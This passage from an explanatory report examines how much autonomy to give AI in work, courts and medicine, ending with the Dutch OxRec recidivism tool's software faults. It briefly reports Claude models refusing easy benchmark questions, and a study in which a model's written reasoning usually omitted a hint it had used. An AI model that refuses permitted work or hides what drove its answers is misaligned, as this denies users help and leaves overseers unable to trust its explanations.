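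### Checklists for delegation

Many organisations have no reliable figures for m, h or K, and some considerations don't fit into a cost. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers a checklist for office teams that use AI. It asks how clearly defined a task is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done this kind of task before. The answers lead to one of four tiers:

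- In tier 1, a person does the work with help from AI.
- In tier 2, the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it before use.
- In tier 3, a person checks a sample afterwards.
- In tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits, and people monitor the limits and carry out occasional audits.

| Definition of task; ease of checking; AI's record | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Serious errors |
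|---|---|---|---|
| High; high; mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High; high; established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High; medium; established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium; medium; established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium; medium; emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record on this task | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

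Only the AI's record on the task in question counts, not its general reputation. Drafting a work order for a pump could reach tier 3. Sentencing a burglar falls under "no AI", because the result is hard to check and an error is serious.

The matrix is stricter than the referral rule, since AI never gets beyond tier 2 when errors are serious, however rare. In eye screening, it would require a person to review every result. That could leave patients worse off where the realistic alternative is no examination. Bara designed the matrix for office work and describes its thresholds as estimates that still need testing.

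*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), by the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan American organisation, does compare AI with the alternatives. Under its framework, an agency first defines the problem it wants to solve and checks that it is ready to use AI. It then rejects any use with unacceptable features unless it can fix them. Such uses include systems that make detention or sentencing decisions without the possibility of substantial human review, and systems that impair a person's right to contest a decision. No saving can make up for failing this screening, whereas under the referral rule a large enough saving can outweigh anything.

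An agency then rates the remaining systems by risk and likely benefit. Any system that influences bail, sentencing or parole counts as a substantial risk. The agency should generally avoid such a system if its benefits are small or unproven, but may proceed if they are substantial and there are safeguards such as independent testing, a pilot and a way for people to challenge decisions. Under the framework, the agency also compares AI with the best other use of the same money, which might be more staff or training.

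In September the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applied the framework to hypothetical examples of three uses: drafting police reports, helping public defenders with research and paperwork, and classifying prisoners. Michigan is about to try the third in practice. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on December 1. A prisoner's classification affects movement, supervision and access to education. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but their announcement did not explain how they calculated this. By the council's standards, the figure deserves little trust until somebody independent has tested it. Running a pilot before wider use does follow the framework's advice.

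### Does the machine have to be better at everything?

Under Bolander's more demanding test, an organisation should automate a task, partly or fully, only if it can guarantee at least the same quality as before "on all parameters". Bolander also argues that AI should increase transparency, fairness and explainability.

Bolander's own example suggests that this is too strict. The Danish company Corti makes software that listens to emergency calls and warns the call-taker of a possible cardiac arrest. It misses some cases and raises quite a few false alarms. Overall, it leads to more cardiac arrests being detected, but also to a few more needless ambulance trips. Bolander approves of the software even though it makes the service worse in that one respect. That seems right, because reaching more people whose hearts have stopped matters more than avoiding a few wasted trips.

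The principle is more convincing for losses that a gain elsewhere can't make up for. Suppose a machine halves the overall error rate for benefit claims from 4% to 2%, but doubles it to 8% for one claimant in ten. Under the referral rule, a person would decide that group's claims if the threshold was 4.5%. But if a review cost $500 instead of $50, the threshold would be 9%, and the machine would decide them. This would fail Bolander's test, and those claimants could reasonably ask why they should bear more errors so that others have fewer.

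Bolander argues that a driverless car that crashes less often than a human driver isn't necessarily better if nobody can understand its crashes. An explanation does help engineers prevent the next crash. But if the car halved the number of deaths, delaying its use until we could explain its crashes would mean more people died. Explanations matter more when an agency refuses someone a benefit, because the claimant needs one to appeal.

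### Undoing errors, appeals and scale

The cost of an error depends partly on whether someone can undo it. Suppose the repair shop adds a test run that catches nine out of ten errors, human or machine, while they still cost only $500 to fix. The average cost of an error falls from $10,000 to $1,450, and the threshold rises from 4.5% to about 7.4%. Making errors easier to reverse can therefore justify more autonomy even if the machine has not improved.

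Appeals can also correct errors, if people know a decision has been made, can understand it and can afford to challenge it. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the error rate, because people who wrongly receive a benefit, for example, probably won't appeal.

A fault in a program can also affect far more cases than one officer's misreading of a rule, because the program repeats it in every case of that kind. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a month. If each has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, there will be about 1,000 errors a month. If instead there is a 1% chance each month of a fault that affects every decision, most months will have no errors, but one in a hundred will have 100,000. The average is the same, so the referral rule gives the same result if K is fixed. But an appeals office that can handle 1,000 cases a month would need more than eight years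 to clear the errors from that one month. The agency can limit the damage by starting with a small share of cases and checking a sample of each batch of decisions before it takes effect.

### Where software developers refuse autonomy

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft which parts of their work they did and did not want AI to handle over the next one to three years. The researchers sorted 1,535 responses from 448 developers by the most autonomy the developer would accept. In 74% of the responses, the developer wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect, or to give the AI even less autonomy. In the other 26%, the developer would let AI decide, including 16% with almost no human involvement.

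Developers accepted the most AI autonomy in testing, security and similar work, where checking is already part of the job. They accepted the least in mentoring, communication and learning, and the next least in design and planning. Some said design mistakes are hard to reverse, which means a high K. Others gave reasons unrelated to errors. One developer refused to let AI mentor people because "relationships are important", and another wanted to keep writing code because it was enjoyable.

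Developers who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, though many still welcomed suggestions. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy.

Three language models sorted the responses, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with them. But the developers all worked for one company that encourages the use of AI, and only 15% of those invited responded. The survey also recorded preferences, so it can't show where autonomy is safe. It does show that handing over mentoring or design may remove the work from which people learn to supervise AI, a drawback that an employer could easily overlook.

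### Raising and withdrawing autonomy

An organisation can give an AI little autonomy at first and raise it as evidence builds up. In Bara's scheme, an AI moves from tier 1 to tier 2 after at least three work cycles (of two weeks each, for example), to tier 3 after another five, and to tier 4 after another eight. The error rate must also stay below a limit, with no critical errors, and the team must have time for the checks that the new tier requires.

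The number of checked cases is a better guide than the number of cycles, because a cycle might contain three tasks or three thousand. The repair shop could run the machine alongside its fitters until the shop had checked enough common bearings to be confident that the error rate was below 4.5%. It could then let the machine decide on those bearings and keep referring the rare ones to the fitters.

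After that, the shop needs to keep checking. Bara suggests that teams without earlier data start by sampling 20% of the AI's work. For the 800 common bearings, this means 160 inspections, which cost $8,000. If the machine's error rate is still 1%, the sample will contain one or two errors on average. If the new grease has raised it to 6%, there will be nine or ten. If the shop withdraws autonomy at five errors, it will catch the change about 97% of the time. When the rate is still 1%, it will withdraw autonomy needlessly about 2% of the time. If the shop misses the change, it loses $120,000 per 1,000 bearings compared with full inspection.

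Withdrawing autonomy after any error would be too sensitive a rule, since even a machine with a 1% error rate would lose it about 80% of the time. Checking the sample also requires a more reliable method than ordinary inspection. Fitters are wrong 4% of the time, so many of their disagreements with a good machine would come from their own mistakes. The checkers could settle these disagreements by cutting open the bearings.

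Bara makes demotion much easier than promotion. A critical error, or an excessive error rate for two cycles in a row, leads to immediate demotion. Any team member can trigger it without formal approval. This is sensible when an unnecessary demotion does little harm, as is usually the case if people can take over for a few days. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that agencies also reassess high-risk systems every year, and immediately after a major update, a new use or a new concern about people's rights, whether or not errors have occurred.

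Withdrawing the machine also requires people who can do its work. If the repair shop stops using it, the fitters' inspections rise from 200 to 1,000, and after a year of seeing only rare bearings they may be out of practice with the common type. Bara recommends regular periods in which people do the task without AI, to maintain their skills and measure their error rate again. The shop also needs spare staff or permission to let bearings wait. Otherwise, a manager with a growing queue will be tempted to switch the machine back on before anyone has found the fault.

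## Whether AI lacks creativity and a sense of context

The repair shop could decide what to automate by measuring how often its machine was wrong. Many people would keep some decisions away from AI without measuring anything, because they believe that it lacks creativity and a sense of context. Much of that description no longer fits language models, though it was fair for the AI of the 1970s and still fits a pump monitor.

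### The older case

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic argument about context in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs of the time applied explicit rules to a list of facts. Dreyfus argued that people do not think this way, because knowing which facts matter takes a sense of the situation. Someone betting on a horse race considers the horse's age, its past results and the jockey, but will also notice if they hear that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer could add a rule about quarrels, but the list of facts that might matter is endless. The program would then need more rules for picking out the relevant facts, and further rules for applying those rules.

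MYCIN's advice on the cholera patient is the kind of failure Dreyfus had in mind. Systems that learn from examples don't need anyone to write the endless rules. Dreyfus replied in a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), that such a system would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and bodies.

Bolander was more specific about how learning systems go wrong, and sorted their weaknesses by where they arise.

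| Source | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Missing cases | A car's autopilot took the side of a lorry for a road sign |
| Input | Missing kinds of data | A skin-disease model sees photographs but cannot touch the skin |
| Input | Errors or bias in the data | Specialists label the same picture differently |
| Algorithm | Ignoring context or detail to find a general pattern | Instagram's filter blocked a picture of an Easter cake as nudity |
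| Algorithm | No model of something important, such as other people's beliefs | A driverless car cannot tell what other road users intend |
| Algorithm | Treating a correlation as a cause | A lender's model marks down people whose phone battery is often low |
| Output | No suitable category, or no reasons | A parole system gives a decision without an explanation |

Missing cases are most dangerous when nobody knows they are missing. In 2016, a car's autopilot made a mistake that killed the driver when a lorry crossed the road. Its makers had designed it for motorways, where lorries rarely do this. Another car of the same make crashed in the same way three years later.

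Missing kinds of data can also be hard to spot. A Danish cinema chain had a neural network predict ticket sales from each film's budget, cast, reviews and social media posts. Its predictions were far less accurate than those of the chain's own experts. Bolander thinks this was to be expected, because people can watch a film and judge who will like it.

AI models ignore context partly by design. To recognise a cat on any background, a model has to learn that the background doesn't matter. But the background also distinguishes a road sign on a gantry from the side of a lorry. A model that used every detail would need far more examples, so developers often remove details, including some that would matter for a particular person.

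### What has changed since 2019

Bolander gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of the time, part of the article to continue. Its text was grammatical and began on topic, but by the second paragraph it had turned into a muddled space battle from *Star Wars*. Current models can write long, coherent professional documents, so that criticism is out of date.

Two of Bolander's predictions have also failed. The first was that adding pictures to a language model's training would probably take too much data and computing power, at least with 2019 techniques. The leading models now routinely accept pictures. The second was that developers would have to specifically program in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, because it had not emerged as networks grew.

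*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with about 1,900 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless. OpenAI had not programmed a separate module for any of these abilities. But these are written tests of a familiar kind, so they are weaker evidence about how a model would handle a real conversation with a frightened patient.

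Bolander also doubted that a machine could answer a question nobody had asked before, such as whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Language models can easily answer this question, but it now appears in many published texts, so a fair test needs new questions.

Language models only partly meet Bolander's demand for systems that can explain and discuss their own decisions. They do both fluently, but their explanations can leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

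### Three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, she distinguished three kinds. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. Exploring means finding out what an existing style or set of rules allows, as a chess player does when discovering a new opening. Transforming changes the rules so that new ideas become possible. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new kinds of geometry.

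AI can now explore at the highest level. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

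Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. AI wrote the proofs, but people had posed the problem, which had been open since the late 1970s.

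Neither result is a clear case of transforming, because people chose both questions and Lean accepts a proof only if it follows rules that people fixed beforehand. A proof can still contain a new concept that changes its field, but mathematicians have had only a few weeks to look for one in these. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can reject any number of bad attempts without human help.

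Stories and business ideas have no equivalent of Lean, and the evidence on them is more mixed. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could get up to five ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than stories written without help, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

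Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency across models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the others compared time to a weaver.

Research ideas follow a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts who didn't know who had written each proposal rated the AI's as more novel than those of human researchers. However, only about 200 of the AI's 4,000 ideas were distinct. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out one of the proposals. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell much further than ratings of the human ones, eliminating the AI's lead. An idea can therefore seem original on paper and still be poor, so novelty scores alone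 are weak evidence of creativity in Boden's sense, which also requires value. These studies tested models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Where creativity matters

Diagnosing disease from a retinal scan or estimating how long a bearing will last requires no creativity, and an original diagnosis would usually be wrong. Finding out why a pump wears out a bearing every spring does require some creativity, but the idea only has to be new to the plant. An AI agent that reads the maintenance records could suggest ten possible causes. If a fitter can check each one in ten minutes, it doesn't matter much that only one of them, such as a bent shaft, is right.

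A judge sentencing the burglar has little room for originality. The law sets the range of penalties, and treating like cases alike means the sentence should resemble those in similar cases. A judge might combine treatment, unpaid work and curfew in an unusual way, but changing the rules is up to legislatures and higher courts, which have the authority to do it whether or not they are more imaginative. So AI's creativity, or lack of it, is a poor basis for deciding whether it should sentence people.

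The sameness of AI output matters more. It is useful for judging every pump in a plant by one standard, but dangerous when many organisations rely on the same model, because they will all repeat its mistakes and none will get a different answer that might reveal the error.

### Facts the system never received

Complaints that AI doesn't understand context cover three different failures. A monitor might raise an alarm when someone drills next to a pump because it has no information about the drilling. An agent with access to the site diary might have that information and ignore it. Another might take full account of the drilling and still stop the pump because it gives less weight to lost production than the plant manager would.

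It is easy to confuse a lack of data with poor use of the data available. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* describes a system that assesses life insurance applicants from their medical records. It couldn't tell whether applicants were taking a common anti-nausea drug because of chemotherapy or pregnancy. If the system had only a list of prescriptions, it needed more data, but if the record also mentioned the pregnancy, it needed to use its data better.

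A system that can ask questions can get some of the information it lacks by itself. Microsoft tested this with MAI-DxO, software that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check that the requests make sense.

The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI was first given only two or three sentences about each patient. One patient was a 29-year-old woman who had a sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil and had not improved on antibiotics. The AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file, revealed findings only in response to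 specific requests, and rejected vague ones.

The final study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for those who could not, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

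Choosing questions well also saved money. In the 2025 version of the work, OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases on its own, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. Adding the panel raised accuracy only slightly, to 79.9%, but cut the estimated cost to $2,397 per case because the AI needed far less testing.

This is strong evidence that a language model can work out which facts it lacks and look for them, but weaker evidence about how it would do with real patients. A case file contains what a doctor thought worth writing down, and when the AI ordered a test missing from the file, the second model made up a plausible result. Real patients forget things, and may look much sicker than they say they are. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists they would normally consult.

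epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases, but it too recommends using such models only as an aid until trials have followed patients forward in time. Microsoft's next step is to test the system on patients in the emergency waiting room of a Boston hospital, as KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports.

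Asking for missing context works only if the system can ask and somebody answers. A pump monitor can't phone the site office, and a reoffending score can't reflect a fact that its questionnaire leaves out.

### Facts the system ignored

A model can have every fact it needs and still get an easy question wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times, then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times running, which takes sixteen correct answers.

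| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Each of these models solved nearly every group at least once, so they were capable but unreliable. A few failures, all by Claude models, were refusals to answer.

The figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models used for selection had answered wrongly. They also kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8% of those originals correctly, and nobody tested whether people would get all sixteen right.

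Only some of the errors involved ignoring context. In 73% of wrong answers, the model had misread a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects. In another 8%, it had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked. Suppose a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can hold all of them. A model that ignores the size of the boat will give the traditional solution with seven crossings. Such mistakes made up only about 0.8% of all the answers in the study, but they are worrying in a court or a clinic, where the right decision may depend on the detail that makes a case unusual.

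People do this too. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska similarly objects that a critic of AI in organisations compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement.

However, people and models tend to make mistakes on different tasks. In the study, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. Bolander observed in 2019 that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and gave small talk as an example. Small talk is now easy for both, but the observation still holds for vision. These differences are a reason to pair a person with a machine, provided the person checks the things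 that machines get wrong.

Longer reasoning reduces some of these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its score for all sixteen answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures.

Another common check is to ask the same question several times, but this can't reveal errors that the AI makes every time. Suppose an agent reads photographs of 1,000 gauges. It always misreads 16 of them and misreads another 32 half the time, so a single reading produces about 32 errors. The plant has it read every gauge four times and refers any disagreement to a fitter. The fitter will receive about 28 of the 32 gauges it sometimes misreads, and the agent will misread about 2 of the others all four times. That leaves about 18 undetected errors, 16 of which would remain however many times the agent read the gauges.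 Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the shortfall came from such questions.

A different model may catch some of these persistent errors. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of them correctly, and nine or more of the models got the same question wrong in only two cases. Shared failures were more common in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial question, but that exam deliberately sought questions that models fail. A plant could estimate how often two models fail together on its own gauges before relying on the second.

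### Facts that people weigh differently

Sometimes an AI system takes the relevant fact into account and still reaches a conclusion that people dislike. Judges and language models, for example, have given different weight to a sympathetic defendant's story. In such cases the system understood the fact well enough to describe it but weighed it differently, which critics may mistake for a failure to understand context.

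More data will not settle such a disagreement. If the plant manager thinks the agent gives too little weight to a stopped pump, the manager can set a cost for an hour's lost production and tell the agent to use it. There is no agreed figure for how much a difficult childhood should reduce a burglar's sentence, so somebody has to decide. A model that always follows the majority of past judges applies an answer that nobody has defended.

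People also disagree about such weights, so a difference between a model and one judge doesn't show that the model is wrong. Because of this disagreement, whoever deploys the model is choosing a weighting for everyone it affects.

### Whole jobs

A job combines these difficulties, because a worker has to understand what a client wants, notice the awkward details and produce something good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the work a human professional was paid for. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached about 21%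 by then.

In 2025, AI could do almost none of this work, but a rule that assumed it could do none would have been out of date within a year. Even then, the best agent still fell short on most projects. Letting an agent attempt every project may be reasonable if the client can reject a bad design at a glance, but not if the client would discover the faults only after construction began.

### Setting autonomy by the kind of failure

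Narrow models lack a sense of context by design. A bearing monitor cannot take account of drilling unless an engineer gives it a signal for drilling, however well it has learned from vibration. It can still act alone where its inputs contain nearly everything relevant, or where a missing fact would lead only to a wasted inspection. Narrow models also lack creativity, but this hardly matters because they aren't meant to be creative.

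It is not generally true that language models lack creativity or a sense of context. They can explore, and they can ask for missing facts. They still tend to produce similar ideas and sometimes overlook a detail, but an organisation can measure how often this happens on its own task. The remedy depends on which failure of context it finds.

| Failure | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
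| The fact was missing | Supply the fact and see whether the answer improves | Give the system access to the records, and let it ask questions |
| The system ignored the fact | Point to the fact and see whether the answer improves | Test for consistency, and refer the types of case where it slips |
| The system weighed the fact differently | The answer stays the same although the system describes the fact correctly | Have someone with authority set the weight, or keep the decision with a person |

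A plant could test whether a maintenance agent ignores relevant facts by taking 100 past work orders and writing a second version of each, changing one detail that ought to change the decision. For example, the pump might have a spare in only one of the versions. The plant would give the agent each version four times and count a pair as passed only if all eight answers were right. It could then let the agent schedule the kinds of repair on which it passes nearly every time, and have a planner approve the rest.

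A court could write two versions of the burglar's case that are identical except that in one, the burglar returned the stolen goods the next morning. If the model proposed the same sentence for both, it might be ignoring the return or giving it no weight. If the sentence were six months shorter when the goods were returned, the court would know that the model had used that fact, but would still have to decide whether six months was the right reduction.

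## Predicting who will reoffend

Many courts, prisons and probation services use a risk assessment instrument to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, but still make decisions such as the sentence themselves. These forecasts are much harder to check than a forecast about a pump. A Dutch instrument called OxRec produced wrong probabilities for about seven years before anyone noticed.

### From thirteen answers to a risk band

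OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at Oxford University developed it in 2016, and the Dutch probation services, which advise prosecutors and judges, began using it in 2018. They used it about 44,000 times a year.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, describes how it works. A probation officer answers 13 questions about the person's sex, age, time in prison, current and past violent offences, marriage, education, job, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health. Each answer has a weight. For violent offences, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the score, and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The software adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The standard formula for this type of model, called a Cox regression,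 is

probability = 1 − S^exp(score)

where S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend in the period, and exp(score) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score.

Suppose a man who doesn't misuse drugs has a 20% chance of committing a violent offence within two years. If he did misuse drugs and his other answers were the same, his chance would be about 29%. A woman with his original answers would have about a 5.5% chance.

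The software then places the two-year probability in a band, using cut-offs published in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register under *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*.

| Band | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 30% | Below 10% |
| Medium | 30–49% | 10–29% |
| High | 50% or more | 30% or more |

The burglar's 40% falls in the medium band. If the score is well calibrated, most people in that band will not reoffend within two years, and someone in the high band for violence may have a 70% chance of not committing a violent offence. The thresholds also differ between instruments. Dutch officers also use STATIC-99R for men suspected or convicted of sex offences, and its high band starts at 19.6%. The software shows officers only the band, so they could easily assume "high" means the same thing in both instruments.

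### What went wrong with OxRec

The Inspectorate compared the probation services' software with the published formula and found three faults, all present since 2018.

The most serious error was that the programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for other people. Because prisoners reoffend more, the swap made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. In the Netherlands, nearly half of former prisoners are in trouble with the law again within two years, compared with about 34% of people who received community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026).

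The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula anyway, so the two mistakes cancelled out.

The third fault was that the general forecast used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571. This would lower a correct probability of 50% to 48%, moving a person from the high band to the medium one.

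Even without these faults, the model did not fit the people it was used on, a problem known as distribution shift. Its weights came from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch services also applied it to people who had never been to prison and to suspects who had not been convicted. The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 variables differently. For example, having a job in Sweden meant paid work for at least four hours a month, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's children.

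Before the launch, OxRec's developers had tested it on data from 2011 and 2012 for 15,401 Dutch people. It greatly overestimated their risk, so they lowered everyone's probability in the same way, which corrects the average but can't improve the ranking. The AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which means that if you picked one Dutch reoffender and one non-reoffender at random, the score would rank the non-reoffender as riskier about a third of the time.

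The Dutch version also left out two of the original variables. The services omitted migration background to avoid discrimination, and gave everyone 30.75% of its weight because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. There were no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software scored everyone as having none. The Inspectorate points out that this underestimates the risk for people with a psychosis, for example, and that the developers should have recalculated all the weights, since each depends on which other variables are in the model.

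Officers were unlikely to notice any of this because they often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend. The services also ran too few software tests and had nobody in overall charge of the algorithm. If the two formulas differed mainly in their overall level, the swap would barely have changed the ranking within either group, so checking the AUC for each group would not have revealed it. Comparing predicted with actual reoffending separately for prisoners and non-prisoners would have revealed it, as would working out a few cases by hand from the public formula.

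### How many people got the wrong band

The Inspectorate estimated the effect by calculating the risk for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, with both the correct formula and the services' version.

| Band from the services' version | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

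For general reoffending, 75% of the probabilities were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2 points. Some were wrong by more than 15 points. For violent reoffending, the average errors were 1 point or less.

These percentages count combinations of answers, not people. The methods appendix mentions no weighting for how common each combination is. In a complete list of combinations, half the cases are women and half have a severe mental illness, but most people on probation are men and few have a psychosis. The share of people put in the wrong band could therefore be well above or below 21%.

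The simulation also counted the two omitted variables as errors, so the 21% includes the effects of both the omissions and the software faults. Part of it comes from leaving out migration background, which many people would consider a good decision.

The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the share higher, at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", without explaining the figure. It may be loosely rounded, or it may be the share of cases in which at least one of the two bands was wrong, which must lie between 21% and 27%, depending on how often both were wrong. Either way, "recommendations" is misleading, because nobody had counted recommendations. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) records that when a member of parliament asked about the quarter, the state secretary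 for justice replied with the 21% and 6% and did not mention the difference.

### The pause

The Inspectorate warned the heads of the probation services in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until February 12, 2026, the day the findings became public. State secretary Van Bruggen told parliament that pausing earlier would have been irresponsible because officers first needed new working arrangements.

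The government's reply to the Inspectorate, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says that officers still assess risk during the pause, but with checks such as a colleague's second opinion instead of the score. The services intend to bring OxRec back once they have verified all the software and carried out the Inspectorate's other recommendations. They are also repeating the Dutch validation.

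The ministry regrets the errors but says nobody can now establish whether they changed any advice or sentence, because an officer's reasoning at the time can't be reconstructed. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary adds that there are no known cases of someone receiving a harsher punishment because of a wrong score. This is little reassurance if nobody can identify such cases. The services could at least run the stored answers through the corrected formula to find out how many people were put in the wrong band by the software faults.

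### Why people are harder to predict than pumps

Retraining OxRec on recent Dutch data would remove its worst faults. Some problems would remain, because the records used to train and test such a model are much less informative than a plant's records of its bearings.

Reoffending is harder to observe than a pump breakdown because the police often don't find out who committed a crime such as burglary. Developers therefore use a proxy label, such as a new arrest or conviction. Suppose 20% of people released in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police catch half of them in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts these figures perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend, and testing it against arrest records won't reveal the mistake.

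OxRec's inputs include neighbourhood and income. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because many people with a migration background live in the same districts. The Dutch human rights institute treats both variables as likely substitutes for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions and that there is no reasonable alternative. The Inspectorate found that the probation services had not tested the model without these variables.

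The government replies that income and neighbourhood are both statistically related to reoffending, so leaving them out could make the estimates less realistic. This is a fair point about income, whose effect nobody has measured. It is weak for neighbourhood, because the services had said that it changes the probability by only 0–2% on average. If so, removing it would reduce accuracy only slightly. The services can find out how much each variable matters by retraining the model without it and comparing the results.

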